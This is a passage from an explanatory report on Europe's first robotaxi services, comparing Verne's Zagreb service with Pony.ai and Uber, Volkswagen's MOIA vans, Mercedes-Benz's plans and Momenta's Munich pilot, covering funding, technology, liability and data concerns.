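Verne responded in a written statement, which Dnevnik.ba reproduced in *Verne spreman vratiti NPOO sredstva* (2026). Verne said the authorities had already confirmed the prototypes, the tests and the adoption of rules on automated driving. It said they had yet to assess whether it had built cars adapted for passengers with disabilities, set up the specialised infrastructure, and issued 50,000 free ride vouchers to people with disabilities. The Zagreb service had given only a little over 5,000 rides in total by mid-October. Verne offered to return all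 the funds if it had not met its obligations in full. Dnevnik.ba pointed out that the statement did not mention Level 5.

Finance minister Tomislav Ćorić praised the idea behind the project but could not say whether Croatia would be able to spend any recovered money on something else, according to IntelliNews' *Croatia's robotaxi project faces scrutiny over €89.7mn EU funding* (2026).

Verne filed its final claim on 29 September, the last permitted day, and did not claim any further costs. HRT's *Tvrtka Vern Mate Rimca vraća sav dodijeljeni novac* (2026) concluded, citing SAFU's interpretation, that the company would return the entire advance. Poslovni dnevnik's *Verne predao završni zahtjev bez novih troškova* reported a day later that SAFU was still working out how much Verne owed. The later report fits SAFU's earlier explanation better, because Verne would have to return about €81 million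 of the advance in any case, as it had no accepted costs behind it, and only the remaining €8.77 million was in question. SAFU does not appear to have announced a decision by early December.

Pejković told Hina in October that Verne was ready to repay the full €89.7 million if necessary. SAFU's rules already required Verne to repay about nine tenths of that, so the offer was less generous than it sounds.

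He also told critics that the current Zagreb service has nothing to do with the recovery plan, because private investors pay for all of it and the grant money went only into the two-seater. That is consistent with the terms of the grant, which was for developing a new car, and there is no evidence that Verne spent any of it on the Arcfox service. But the service and the grant are less separate than he suggests. The Commission approved the grant partly because it would help attract private investors, and Verne had the use of the advance for more than three years while looking for them.

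### Why the two-seater is not on the road

Verne says it is still working on the two-seater and wants to put it into service eventually. Cindrić told Mrazović that the regulatory conditions for such a car do not yet exist, and that the cars in the Zagreb service must keep their steering wheels and pedals for now. He presented regulation as one obstacle among others.

Prime Minister Andrej Plenković gave a different explanation on 31 August. As he understood it, the project had not received final approval from the responsible German authority, presumably the KBA. He said Croatia had done its part by providing infrastructure and changing its laws.

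The two accounts are compatible if what was missing was approval of the car itself, which Croatian traffic law cannot provide. Cindrić is partly right about the rules, since the UN amendments for cars without a steering wheel were not yet in force in early December 2026. But the EU's small-series approval route has been open since 2022, so a missing legal basis is unlikely to be the full explanation.

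Verne has not published the safety evidence that this route requires for the two-seater, and the Croatian check of the prototypes did not cover the driving system. Pony.ai's experience with the Arcfox would help only partly, because the two-seater has a different body, with sensors in different places, and needs its own tests. Verne would also have to finish the factory and find the money to build the cars in large numbers, when it can already buy a car that works.

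## The plan announced on 26 March 2026

Pony.ai's cars were already driving test routes in Zagreb when the three companies announced their partnership. According to their joint release, *Verne, Pony.ai, and Uber Partner to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxi Service*, Pony.ai provides the driving system. Verne owns the cars, runs the service, offers rides in its own app and leads efforts to obtain European approvals. Uber also offers the rides in its app and "intends to invest in Verne".

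The service would open in Zagreb "soon", and the companies planned "a fleet of thousands of robotaxis over the next few years". After Zagreb they would expand "potentially into additional European cities and other markets", so they could reach their target with most of the cars outside Europe. Reuters, however, reported that all of the cars would be in European cities (Parodi, 2026, *Uber, Autonomous Mobility Firms to Launch Europe's First Commercial Robotaxis*). Inside the EU, the companies would have to stay within the limit of 1,500 new registrations a year for each vehicle type.

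The release does not mention BAIC, which builds the Arcfox Alpha T5, although the service depends on BAIC for every car.

### What the companies left out

Nobody could tell from the release what a ride would cost, or whether anyone would be sitting in the driving seat.

| | Release of 26 March | Later information |
|---|---|---|
| Opening date | "Soon" | April 2026 |
| Cars at the start | No figure | Ten |
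| Fare | No figure | €1.99 a ride at first |
| Service area | No details | About 90 square kilometres, including the airport |
| Removal of safety operators | No mention of operators | "As soon as possible", subject to approvals |
| Each company's share of the fare | No figure | Apparently still secret in early December |
| Size of Uber's investment | No figure | Apparently still secret in early December |

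The number of cars, the fare and the area come from a May report in Claims Journal (2026). When the service opened in April, Tech.eu reported the companies' aim for the operators.

The gaps caused some confusion. InsideEVs found it unclear whether a safety monitor would be in the car, and told readers they would need Uber's app. Verne's app came first, and Uber's was due to follow some months later. The Recursive expected Verne to carry only its own employees at first. On the day of the announcement, James Peng, Pony.ai's chief executive, told investors that the partners "actually have launched the first commercial robotaxi services in Europe", according to the transcript *Q4 2025 Pony.ai Inc Earnings Call*. The public could not book a ride until April.

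The companies did not disclose how they will divide revenue, but companies seldom do. They also gave no date for removing the operators, which is a more serious omission because a fleet of thousands makes little commercial sense with a paid operator in every car.

### The Arcfox and its driving system

The Arcfox Alpha T5 has a range of up to 273 miles (about 440 km) under the European test procedure. Pony.ai and BAIC developed the robotaxi version together and first showed it at the Shanghai motor show in April 2025, according to Gasgoo (2025). The robotaxi uses the seventh generation of Pony.ai's driving system, which the company also fits to cars from Toyota and the Chinese carmaker GAC.

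The car has 34 sensors, most of which are nine lidars, 14 cameras and four radars that scan the street. The others are four microphones, two water sensors and a collision detector. Pony.ai's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026), which contains its annual report to the American securities regulator, gives the whole set a range of up to 650 metres. A car at 50 km/h takes about 47 seconds to cover that distance, so the long range is more useful on a motorway than in central Zagreb, where a parked van can hide a child ten metres away.

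Pony.ai's software merges the sensor readings into one picture. By choosing this software, Verne gave up the extra safeguard of Mobileye's separate perception systems, at least for this service.

Four chips from the American company Nvidia do the computing. Gasgoo's *Pony.ai unveils Gen-7 Robotaxi at 2025 Hong Kong Auto Expo* (2025) gives their combined capacity as 1,016 trillion operations a second, and the system's design life as ten years or 600,000 km. A car that drives 164 km a day would reach both limits at the same time. A busy taxi can easily drive further, so the system would probably reach its distance limit first.

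The car has two fallback modes for when something breaks, which run on separate sensors and computers. In the first, it drives on to a safe place. If the fault is too serious for that, the second stops the car in its lane without a collision. The main computer's processors check one another's results and can take over one another's work, and a second power supply keeps the computer running if the first fails.

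These backups protect mainly against broken parts. They may help less when the software misjudges a scene, because a second computer with similar training could make the same mistake. Stopping in the lane helps protect the passengers, but it can hold up the traffic behind them. Zagreb's trams share many streets with cars, so one stranded Arcfox could block a tram line until somebody moved it.

Pony.ai says the parts of its seventh-generation driving kit cost 70% less than those of the sixth. The Robot Report says the cost of computing fell by 80% and that of solid-state lidar by 68%. Pony.ai attributes the saving to its switch to automotive-grade components, which meet carmakers' standards for durability and suit mass production. The 70% figure excludes the car itself, and Pony.ai did not publish the baseline cost.

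Pony.ai's other cost claims are hard to reconcile. In April 2025 Peng told reporters that the new robotaxis cost 20–30% less than Waymo's, but gave no exact figures, according to TechNode (2025). TechNode put the cost of a Waymo car at $100,000 to $200,000, so even a car 30% cheaper than the low end of that range would cost $70,000. A year later, Pony.ai expected its 2027 robotaxi to cost less than RMB 230,000 (about $33,000) in China, including the base vehicle, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis* (2026). Either Pony.ai expected its costs to fall by more than half in two years, or the two claims cover different costs. The lower figure is a forecast for the Chinese market. A buyer in Croatia would also have to pay for shipping, import duty and meeting European rules.

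### Teaching the system a new city

A car that drives well in Guangzhou still needs preparation for Zagreb. The first step is to survey the streets for the car's map.

The system must then adapt to the way people drive, cycle and walk there. Pony.ai does much of this in simulation, using a training system called PonyWorld that creates traffic scenes in which other road users react to the car. The driving software tries out manoeuvres, receives a score for each result and gradually learns to choose those that score well, a method known as reinforcement learning. Pony.ai's *Annual Report 2025* argues that software trained only to imitate human drivers could never drive better than they do. For a new city, engineers make the simulated traffic resemble the local kind, then test the software on real streets. The "public-road validation" under way in Zagreb in March was presumably this last step.

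Tiancheng Lou, Pony.ai's chief technology officer, told investors on the earnings call that this does not require a huge amount of local data. He argued that driving is a negotiation with the people around you, and that there is "no difference whether you are in Guangzhou, in Shenzhen or in Zagreb". In his view, the same situations, such as a fallen bicycle or a driver who changes lanes without looking, occur everywhere with different probabilities.

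That exception is larger than Lou suggested. If the software has the wrong probabilities, it may brake for things that hardly ever happen in Zagreb, or fail to brake for things that do. The simulator can correct this only if its traffic behaves like real Zagreb traffic, and engineers have to learn that behavior from the city's streets. Still, the adaptation seems to have been fairly quick, since the first rides without an operator came about five months after the service opened.

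### Why Uber stopped building and started listing

Uber once tried to build self-driving cars itself. In March 2018 one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety operator was looking at her phone. In 2020 Uber sold its self-driving unit to the American developer Aurora, according to The Next Web's *Uber, Pony.ai, and Rimac's Verne announce Europe's first commercial robotaxi service* (2026). Uber has since relied on other companies' cars.

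Besides Pony.ai, Uber's partners include the Chinese developers Momenta and WeRide. Movemnt also lists the British developer Wayve and the American carmaker Rivian. Earlier in March 2026, Uber and the chipmaker Nvidia had announced plans to expand their robotaxi service in 28 cities in North America, Europe, Australia and Asia.

Uber already has the customers, and nobody yet knows which driving system will turn out best. If it lists several, it can drop the ones that disappoint without losing the billions that each developer has spent. But a successful robotaxi company may stop needing Uber. Verne has its own app in Zagreb, and regular passengers could switch to it. A stake in Verne would give Uber some protection, since Uber would profit from a ride whichever app the passenger used. Uber has not given this as its reason for investing.

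### Pony.ai's way into Europe

In 2025, Pony.ai spent $217 million on research and development, took in $90 million in revenue from all its businesses, and had an operating loss of $261 million. Much of the research cost stays the same whether the software drives a thousand cars or ten thousand, so foreign partners who buy their own cars and pay to use the software are attractive customers.

Higher fares are another reason to go abroad. Peng told investors that fares are lower in China than in many other markets, and that he expected "definitely a lot better margins overseas". Pony.ai aimed to be in more than 20 cities by the end of 2026, nearly half of them outside China. That growth is unlikely to come in the United States, where a January 2025 rule bars the sale of connected cars with automated driving software from companies under Chinese control, starting with the 2027 model year.

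Pony.ai had begun its European work in Luxembourg. By the spring of 2025 it had a permit to test Level 4 robotaxis there and had opened a European hub, EVMagz noted. In October 2025 it agreed with Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Opel, to develop robotaxis for Europe, with the first test vehicles based on a Peugeot electric van. It also has a partnership with Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing competitor of Uber. None of this had led to a paid service, and The Next Web described Zagreb as Pony.ai's first commercial deployment in Europe.

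Juurikas (2026), in *Europe*, a commentary for EVwire, pointed out that most of Pony.ai's other European partnerships seemed to depend on Stellantis, whereas Verne gave the Chinese-built Arcfox its own way into the market. He also thought Pony.ai badly needed a partner to lead the approval work. Verne can deal with the Croatian authorities and the city, but it can't do all of that work alone, because a vehicle authority will want safety evidence about the driving system, and Pony.ai holds most of it.

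### What Verne gained besides a car

The partnership gave Verne a working robotaxi while its own two-seater was still a prototype. Juurikas saw further benefits. Verne's depots and staff would have cars to look after, and its app could attract users gradually while Uber supplied passengers from its much larger customer base. If the two-seater ever enters service, Uber's app could offer rides in it too. The Next Web suggested that Uber's name might also help Verne with regulators.

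Juurikas believed that without this deal, Verne would very likely have worked with the Chinese company Baidu and the American ride-hailing company Lyft, and deployed Baidu's RT6 robotaxi. If this informed guess is right, Verne's realistic choice in 2026 was between two Chinese suppliers.

### Following one fare

If a passenger in Zagreb books through Uber, Uber takes the payment, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. In China, where Pony.ai runs its own fleet, ride-hailing platforms deduct a fee for finding the customer and send the rest of the fare to Pony.ai. In Zagreb, Verne owns the cars, so the money presumably goes to Verne, which then pays Pony.ai. Uber would probably get nothing from a ride booked through Verne's own app.

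How Verne pays Pony.ai is unknown. Leo Wang, Pony.ai's chief financial officer, told investors that partners who fund the cars pay either a share of the revenue or a licence fee for the software. He did not say which applies in Zagreb, and the difference could be important to Verne.

| For one car | Busy day, 20 rides | Quiet day, 10 rides |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers pay | €200 | €100 |
| Uber keeps | €40 | €20 |
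| If Pony.ai takes 30% of the rest | Pony.ai €48, Verne €112 | Pony.ai €24, Verne €56 |
| If Pony.ai charges €48 a day | Pony.ai €48, Verne €112 | Pony.ai €48, Verne €32 |

The two arrangements give the same result on the busy day. If Verne's own costs are €60 per car per day, it loses €4 per car on the quiet day with a revenue share and €28 with a fixed fee. A new service has many quiet days, so Verne would be safer with a revenue share. Pony.ai would prefer the fixed fee until the cars were busy.

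Verne's service could bring in little money at the start. On its record day in Shenzhen in March 2026, Pony.ai averaged 25 rides a car. At that rate, and at €1.99 a ride, Verne's ten cars would have taken in less than €500 a day in total, and Verne still had to put an operator in every car. Pony.ai's net revenue that day was about $2.25 a ride, while the whole Zagreb fare was worth about $2.33. Peng expected better margins abroad, but they would not come until the fare rose to a normal level.

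Even then, three companies have to share each fare. In an ordinary Uber ride, most of the money goes to a driver, who also supplies, fuels and cleans the car. Without a driver, the same money has to cover the car, charging, cleaning, insurance, remote staff and the driving software before anyone makes a profit. Waymo can accept a loss on its cars to support its software business. Verne has no other part of the service to offset its losses, while Pony.ai and Uber both operate in many other cities, so Verne seems the most at risk of the three from thin margins.

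### After a crash

Splitting the work saved time. Verne opened to the public within two weeks of the announcement, which it could not have done with its own car. Pony.ai did not have to build depots or find customers in a country where few people knew its name. The drawback would become apparent after a serious accident.

If an Arcfox hit a cyclist because one of its lidars was slightly misaligned, more than one company might be at fault. Verne's mechanics may have refitted the lidar badly after a repair, or BAIC's mounting may have worked loose. Pony.ai's software should perhaps have detected the problem and stopped the car. The cyclist could claim compensation without first establishing which company was at fault, since EU law requires every car to be insured for injuries to others. The insurer and the companies would then argue about who should bear the cost, and much of the evidence would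 be in data recorded by Pony.ai's system.

When a product's manufacturer is outside the EU, EU product liability law lets an injured person also claim against the importer. A new directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software. If Verne imports the cars itself, it could be liable for a defect in a system it did not design and can't fully inspect. A contract could oblige Pony.ai to reimburse Verne, but the companies have not published their contracts.

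Criminal responsibility and financial liability can fall on different parties. After the Arizona crash, prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, although American investigators had found that its poor safety practices contributed to the death. The safety operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operators in Zagreb had reason to want a clear answer about their own criminal liability, especially as one company ran the cars and another wrote the software they were supervising.

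The release also does not specify whether Verne or Pony.ai provides remote assistance. Pony.ai's remote staff in China each watch several cars and suggest a new route or a place to pull over, but they do not directly control the driving. If a car in Zagreb received a wrong suggestion, one question would be who trained the person who made it.

To obtain EU approval, the partners would at least have to write these duties down, but the public would not see the contracts.

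### Chinese software on European streets

Press coverage soon noted the technology's origin. *The robotaxi has arrived in Europe… if you live in Zagreb* (newmobility.news, 2026) described the European dream of catching up with the United States and China, then added, "Don't be mistaken: the underlying tech is Chinese".

Part of the concern is commercial. If Pony.ai raised its prices, or if a government restricted its business, Verne could not simply install another company's software in the Arcfox. A different system would probably need other sensors and computers, new tests and new approval. Verne expects all driving systems to become much alike, but similar systems can still be hard to exchange. Verne also depends on Nvidia, not only on China, because the computers need Nvidia's chips.

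Governments worry more about data and control. A robotaxi films streets all day, including faces, number plates and roadside sites such as embassies and barracks. Pony.ai has its headquarters in Guangzhou, and Chinese law obliges companies to support the state's intelligence work when asked. Somebody who could alter the software might also stop a whole fleet at once, or do something worse, and a driverless car has no driver to brake as an ordinary connected car does.

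These fears also exist outside the West. In 2021 China's military reportedly banned Tesla cars from its sites because of their cameras. There is no public evidence that Pony.ai has misused recordings or control of its cars, in Zagreb or elsewhere, though misuse of data would be hard to detect from outside.

Pony.ai responds to concerns about control by saying that its remote staff can't drive the cars. It argues in the *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* that hackers have fewer ways in because the system relies less on remote control. This is a fair point about one kind of attack, since an intruder can do less with a channel that can't steer the car. But it doesn't address software updates, which the company that writes them could use to change how the car drives without having to hack it.

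European law offers some protection. UN rules that the EU applies to new cars require makers to guard against hacking and to manage software updates securely. EU data protection law restricts transfers of personal data to China, including access from China to data stored in Europe. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined the video app TikTok €530 million, largely because it had not shown that European users' data was adequately protected when staff in China viewed it. TikTok challenged the decision. The same legal problem could arise if an engineer in Guangzhou opened a recording of a Zagreb street to study a near miss. Developers need such recordings to improve their systems.

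Defenders of the partnership can also point out that Europeans already buy Chinese cars with cameras and internet connections, and that Verne, a European company, owns and runs this fleet. But European ownership helps only if Verne really controls the recordings and software updates. It could keep the recordings on servers in the EU, log each time Pony.ai's staff view them, and refuse any update that an independent laboratory had not checked. That would slow improvements and cost money that a service with a €1.99 fare does not have to spare. The American ban avoids relying on such checks, but a similar ban in Europe would have ruled out the system the Zagreb service runs on. Neither Verne nor Pony.ai appears to have said publicly where the Zagreb recordings go or who has the final say on updates.

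## Volkswagen, Mercedes and Momenta

European cities that are wary of Chinese driving software have few other suppliers to choose from, and Volkswagen wants to become one. In March 2026 its subsidiary MOIA was testing self-driving electric vans in Germany and preparing to send some to Oslo. It planned to sell complete fleets to transport operators. Volkswagen builds the van in Hanover and MOIA advertises the product as "made in Europe", but the driving software comes from Mobileye, the Israeli company whose system Verne had once chosen for its two-seater.

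Mercedes-Benz was planning a robotaxi version of its S-Class limousine, using driving software from Nvidia in one project and from the Chinese developer Momenta in another. Momenta was also preparing a service in Munich with Uber. Volkswagen and Mercedes both depended on foreign software for their robotaxis, much as Verne did.

### Volkswagen's second attempt

MOIA started as a ride service in 2016, according to Walsroder Zeitung's *Diesen autonom fahrenden ID.Buzz will Volkswagen ab 2027 in Hannover bauen* (2026). Since 2019 it has carried passengers in Hamburg in vans with human drivers. It specialises in ride-pooling, in which passengers heading the same way share a van that stops at fixed points marked only in the app.

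Volkswagen originally planned to automate this service with Argo AI, an American developer that it and Ford controlled, and to open in Hamburg in 2025. The two carmakers stopped funding Argo in October 2022, and it closed. Volkswagen then had to start again with Mobileye's driving system.

The resulting van, the ID. Buzz AD, has a longer wheelbase and a higher roof than the ordinary ID. Buzz and seats four passengers. MOIA's *Autonomous ridepooling* lists 27 sensors (13 cameras, nine lidars and five radars), along with backup systems for braking, steering and power. Pony.ai's Arcfox also has 27 sensors, including nine lidars. Mobileye and Pony.ai differ more in how they use the sensor data, since only Mobileye keeps separate perception systems.

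Mobileye also restricts what its software may plan, using a set of formal rules that it published in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One rule sets the minimum gap behind another vehicle. It assumes that the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The van, meanwhile, goes on accelerating until it reacts, and then brakes only moderately. The gap *d* must be at least

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

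where *v* is the van's speed, *u* the speed of the vehicle ahead, ρ the van's reaction time, *a* its greatest acceleration, *b* its moderate braking and *B* the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead. Suppose both drive at 50 km/h, the van reacts in half a second and can accelerate at 2 m/s², and the two braking rates are 4 and 8 m/s². The van must then stay about 23 metres behind. If another car cuts in and shortens the gap, the van has to brake until the distance is safe again.

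Authorities can easily check such a rule, which is useful when a maker has to prove that its system is safe. But the rule can't help with a cyclist the sensors have missed, and its results depend on the chosen braking rates. If the assumed rates are too cautious, the van leaves gaps that other drivers keep filling.

Mobileye builds its maps with data from many private cars that carry its cameras, including Volkswagens. The cars send back compact descriptions of lanes, signs and junctions, which Mobileye combines. This should make it cheaper to launch in a new city and to detect when lanes have moved.

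A driverless van shared by strangers also needs a system to handle more of the driver's other duties than a robotaxi with one passenger does. MOIA's (2025) announcement of the Oslo project describes a system that checks who is boarding and monitors the cabin.

### Ten vans in Hamburg

MOIA had promised passenger rides from mid-2025. It opened to the public on 15 July 2026, about a year late, according to trend.at's *VW-Tochter startet Fahrten mit selbstfahrenden Kleinbussen* (2026). A spokesman said there had been earlier rides that were not open to the public. MOIA's *Autonomous Mobility in Hamburg* (2026) confirms that employees and selected participants had taken test rides since 2025.

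Only selected residents who had registered in advance could book the free rides, which covered parts of Winterhude, Barmbek and Wandsbek and always had a safety operator on board, according to MOIA (2026). Popa (2026), in *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*, reported that up to five vans ran at first, in an area of about four square miles (10 km²) that would grow to around 14 square miles (36 km²). Popa also reported that Volkswagen was the first major European carmaker to launch an autonomous passenger service in Europe.

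By early December, more than 1,000 people could book rides and MOIA was using ten vans, according to Radio Hamburg's *Tests zum autonomen Fahren in Hamburg werden ausgeweitet*. Several thousand people had joined the waiting list by July, so most were probably still waiting. The vans still carried safety operators.

The Hamburg service belongs to ALIKE, a research project led by Hochbahn, the city's public transport company. Hochbahn has ten vehicles of its own from another maker, Holon, and hopes to let its employees ride in them from January 2027. ALIKE was due to end in October 2026 but now runs until the end of June 2027. Its original budget was €52 million, half of it from the federal government. The full amount equals €2.6 million for each vehicle in the two fleets, although it also pays for research and for a booking system that connects with public transport.

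### Oslo and Berlin

Oslo already had self-driving cars when it chose MOIA. Since 2023 the transport authority Ruter and the operator Holo had run a trial in Groruddalen, a valley of outer suburbs, most recently with cars from the Chinese maker Nio. In December 2025 Ruter (2025) announced that six ID. Buzz vans would replace them from June 2026, in an area of 22 square kilometres with about 500 km of road. Passenger service was due to stop from March until June for the change of vehicles, and Uber, Pony.ai and Verne announced the Zagreb plan during this planned break.

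It may have stayed closed longer than planned. In mid-July MOIA was still preparing its passenger pilot in Norway. In August, according to *Ruter vil kjøpe flere busser fra Europa* (Viseth, 2026), Ruter showed one of the Volkswagen vans at a political festival in Arendal, where its communications director, Elisabeth Skarsbø Moen, said that Europe's car industry had failed to keep up with China's technology. Neither Ruter nor MOIA appears to have announced since then that passengers are riding again.

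Berlin's plan was similar. The city's transport company, BVG, and MOIA planned to carry selected passengers for free from early 2026 in 15 square kilometres in the west and north-west of the city. EVMagz reported around 80 stops and service on weekdays from 9:00 to 16:00. The trial was to last until 2027. In July, however, MOIA presented only its Hamburg service as an open passenger pilot in Germany, and there is no clear sign that Berlin's passenger rides had begun by early December.

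### Selling the whole fleet

In June 2025 MOIA presented a robotaxi package for transport companies, since it doesn't want to run the service in every city itself. The package consists of the van with Mobileye's system, software to manage the fleet and bookings, and training for the operator's staff (MOIA, 2025). The software also covers remote supervision, which German law requires. Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, promised "large-scale deployment in Europe and the US" beginning in 2026.

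The work would be divided as it is in Oslo, where MOIA supplies the vans, the fleet software and the app, Holo runs the fleet, and Ruter fits the service into its public transport. Verne had to find three kinds of expertise in three companies, but a city that buys from MOIA needs only an operator, and it often already has one with depots and mechanics.

Volkswagen began pre-series production in Hanover in March 2026 and planned to reach around 500 vans that year, for projects in Europe and the United States, according to MOIA's *Europe’s first industrially produced roboshuttle with Mobileye technology enters pre-series production* (2026). The vans pass through the same production stages as any other ID. Buzz. Workers then add the roof module with its sensors and a computer on the front passenger side, and calibrate the sensors. As of September, full production was still due to start in 2027.

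The approval has taken longer than Volkswagen hoped. In December 2025, ARY News' *Germany's VW to roll out self-driving electric minibus in Oslo* cited the company's aim of getting permission for driverless operation in Europe and the United States by the end of 2026. In the same week, MOIA gave 2027 as its target for EU type approval. It does not appear to have received that approval by early December 2026, so its vans still needed someone in the driver's seat on European streets.

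### Mercedes and the S-Class

Mercedes sells two driving automation systems to private owners, and neither is a robotaxi. Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that German authorities approved in 2021, worked on some motorways, but Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class presented in January 2026. Mercedes's newer assistance system steers through city traffic from one address to another, but it is only Level 2. Headlines about a Mercedes that "drives itself" through a city usually refer to this newer system.

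Mercedes also has two separate S-Class robotaxi projects. In Abu Dhabi, Mercedes planned to supply the car and Momenta the driving system, with the local mobility company Lumo as operator. Mercedes also agreed to develop an S-Class robotaxi with Nvidia's system, for which Uber would take the bookings. By early December 2026, neither project appears to have led to public robotaxi service in Europe or an opening date for a European city.

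Mercedes and Nvidia extended their partnership on 16 October. *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA Plot Level 4 Robolimousines* (Zurvas, 2026) lists the main parts of the technology as Hyperion, Nvidia's standard set of sensors and computers; Alpamayo, its family of AI driving models; and Halos, its safety technology. These work with MB.OS, the operating system Mercedes wrote for its cars. The computer comes from Nvidia's Drive AGX range, which Mercedes is adopting to help it reach Level 4, according to *Mercedes Is Marching Towards Level 4 Autonomy Thanks To Nvidia* (Anderson, 2026).

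Nvidia's approach uses a neural network, trained on large amounts of driving, to turn sensor readings into a planned path. More conventional software then checks the path against explicit safety rules. The network can handle scenes that engineers didn't anticipate, but it is harder to examine than the conventional software. Regulators will probably want to know what happens when the two disagree, and how often the rules stop the car unnecessarily.

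Mercedes and Nvidia were cautious about robotaxis in their October agreement. *Mercedes-Benz extends Nvidia partnership for automated driving* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes automated luxury-car services as "a development objective", and the companies spoke of highly automated driving "in the next decade". Jörg Burzer, Mercedes's technology chief, called Nvidia the company's most important strategic partner in automated driving. This is awkward for Momenta, which supplies driver assistance for Mercedes cars in China and has Mercedes as an investor.

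Mercedes also has a different business in mind from MOIA's. An S-Class costs more than €100,000 without the Level 4 equipment. To recover that cost, an operator would have to charge closer to a chauffeur's price than a bus fare, and its customers would probably be hotels, airports and business travellers. Saving the chauffeur's wages would be worth more in this market than in a shared van, but the market is small, and some customers expect help with their bags, which a driverless car can't provide.

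### How Momenta learns from other people's cars

Momenta, founded in 2016 and based in Suzhou, gets most of its revenue from Level 2 driver-assistance software, which carmakers install in cars they sell to the public, mainly in China. By 2025, hundreds of thousands of cars were using it. Momenta wants to fund its robotaxis with this revenue and train them with data from the cars.

Momenta calls this process a flywheel. It begins in a private car, when the software detects an event that might be useful for training, such as the driver braking when the system would have continued. The car saves a short recording and sends it to Momenta. Automated tools discard the ordinary cases, label the rest and add them to the training data. Engineers test the retrained software in simulation and on the road before releasing it to customers' cars, which then detect new mistakes. Momenta's robotaxis use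 much of the same software, with extra sensors and backup systems.

This helps most with rare events. Suppose a child on a scooter rolls out between parked cars once every million kilometres. Ten test cars that each drive 200 km a day would meet such a child about once every 500 days. If 300,000 private cars each drive 30 km a day, they cover nine million kilometres and meet nine such children daily. Momenta also doesn't have to pay the drivers.

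The data has weaknesses, though. When the driver of a Level 2 car intervenes, the recording shows that the driver was worried but not whether the system would have hit anything. Private cars usually have fewer sensors than a robotaxi, and most of those with Momenta's software are in China, where scooters and delivery riders behave differently from cyclists in Munich. Large amounts of such data can improve the software, but to prove that it is safe with nobody at the wheel, Momenta still needs to test the robotaxi itself.

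MOIA can benefit in a similar way, since Mobileye also collects data from ordinary cars. Pony.ai relies more on simulation and its own fleet. Nobody has published results from the three systems on the same streets, so it is impossible to say which method works best.

### Munich, 18 November 2026

Uber and Momenta announced their partnership in May 2025 for markets outside the United States and China. They aimed to launch in Europe in early 2026 with safety operators on board, and in September 2025 they chose Munich for their tests. They were still preparing in March 2026, and passengers had to wait until November.

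In late July Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, gave Momenta a permit for Level 4 tests in city traffic throughout the country, according to *Momenta erhält deutschlandweite Zulassung für Testfahrten der Stufe 4* (2026). The permit does not approve driverless service. Momenta can test in another German city without applying again. The company said no other Chinese company had received such a permit.

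The pilot opened on 18 November in much of northern Munich, including the area around the Olympic Park. Passengers register in Uber's app and order an ordinary UberX, Electric or Comfort ride. The app may assign a robotaxi if a suitable one is available (Monika, 2026, *Uber, Momenta launch Robotaxi pilot operation in Munich*). The robotaxi ride is free. Otherwise a human driver takes the job, so the passenger still gets a ride. MOIA, which has ten vans and its own service area, can't offer that fallback.

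This kind of mixed service also lets Uber send robotaxis only on trips they handle well. If a street is closed or heavy snow falls, Uber can send a human driver instead, and the passenger may never notice. This is convenient for passengers but makes the technology harder to judge, since a low rate of problems could partly reflect the selection of easy trips.

Uber and Momenta plan to extend the pilot to other parts of Munich. They do not appear to have published the number of cars or a date for removing the operators. TMTPost's *Momenta联合Uber在德国慕尼黑启动Robotaxi试运营* noted that the pilot was not yet a fully driverless commercial service. Waymo also has plans for Munich, so Momenta may soon face a competitor with far more driverless experience.

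### The five questions

Zagreb was ahead on most of the questions that sort claims to be first.

| | Zagreb, April 2026 | Hamburg, December 2026 | Munich, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do riders pay? | Yes, €1.99 | No | No |
| Can anyone book? | No, Verne admits people from a waiting list | No, just over 1,000 registered users | No, selected Uber customers, who may get an ordinary car |
| Is someone in the driving seat? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
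| How large is the service area? | About 90 km² | About 10 km² at the start, with 36 km² planned | Much of northern Munich, with no published figure |
| How many cars run? | Ten | Ten | No published figure |

Mercedes has no column because it had no European service to compare. The phrase "selected Uber customers" comes from Rhein-Zeitung's *Robotaxis* (2026).

The fleets in Zagreb and Hamburg were the same size, so Verne's main advantages were the fare and the larger area. The fare is the weaker evidence, because €1.99 could not have covered the operator's wages and MOIA could have charged as much if its research project and permits allowed it. The area matters more, because Zagreb's cars went to the airport while MOIA's vans stayed in a few districts. By September, Zagreb had also moved ahead in removing the operator, when its first invited passengers rode without one.

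### Did the German carmakers lose time?

One explanation for Verne's lead is that the German carmakers chose a slow route. They wanted full approval for a purpose-built vehicle, and Volkswagen also wanted contracts with public transport companies. Verne bought a working robotaxi, put an operator in it and started service.

The dates support this only in part. MOIA began carrying passengers in Hamburg before it had full approval. Like Verne, it opened under test conditions with an operator, so the approval procedure cannot explain why it was a year late. The collapse of Argo is a better explanation, because it left Volkswagen without its driving system less than three years before the planned opening. Momenta had no public transport contract and was not seeking to build its own vehicle, yet it opened four months after MOIA. Mercedes, whose robotaxi plans had little to do with buses, had not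 opened a service.

Verne's speed is also slightly misleading, because Pony.ai had spent years developing the system in China before Verne went from announcement to first public rides in two weeks. Volkswagen could have bought a finished Chinese system too, but that would have been hard to reconcile with its talk of "technological sovereignty".

Public transport contracts did slow some things down. Oslo stopped its service for months to change vehicles. Berlin planned a trial that would run from 9:00 to 16:00, hours Uber would be unlikely to accept. Hamburg's project has a fixed budget and an end date, and its partners have to evaluate the results, so they have more reason to be thorough than to charge fares or add cars quickly.

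Seeking full approval may delay Volkswagen more at the next step, removing the operator. Verne did so on some rides in September, while Volkswagen expected to wait for an approval that had been pushed back to 2027. But Volkswagen did not strictly have to wait for EU approval, because it could have applied under Germany's 2021 law. Outsiders can't tell whether its system was not ready, it preferred to prove its case once for the whole EU, or both.

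### Would the slow route scale better?

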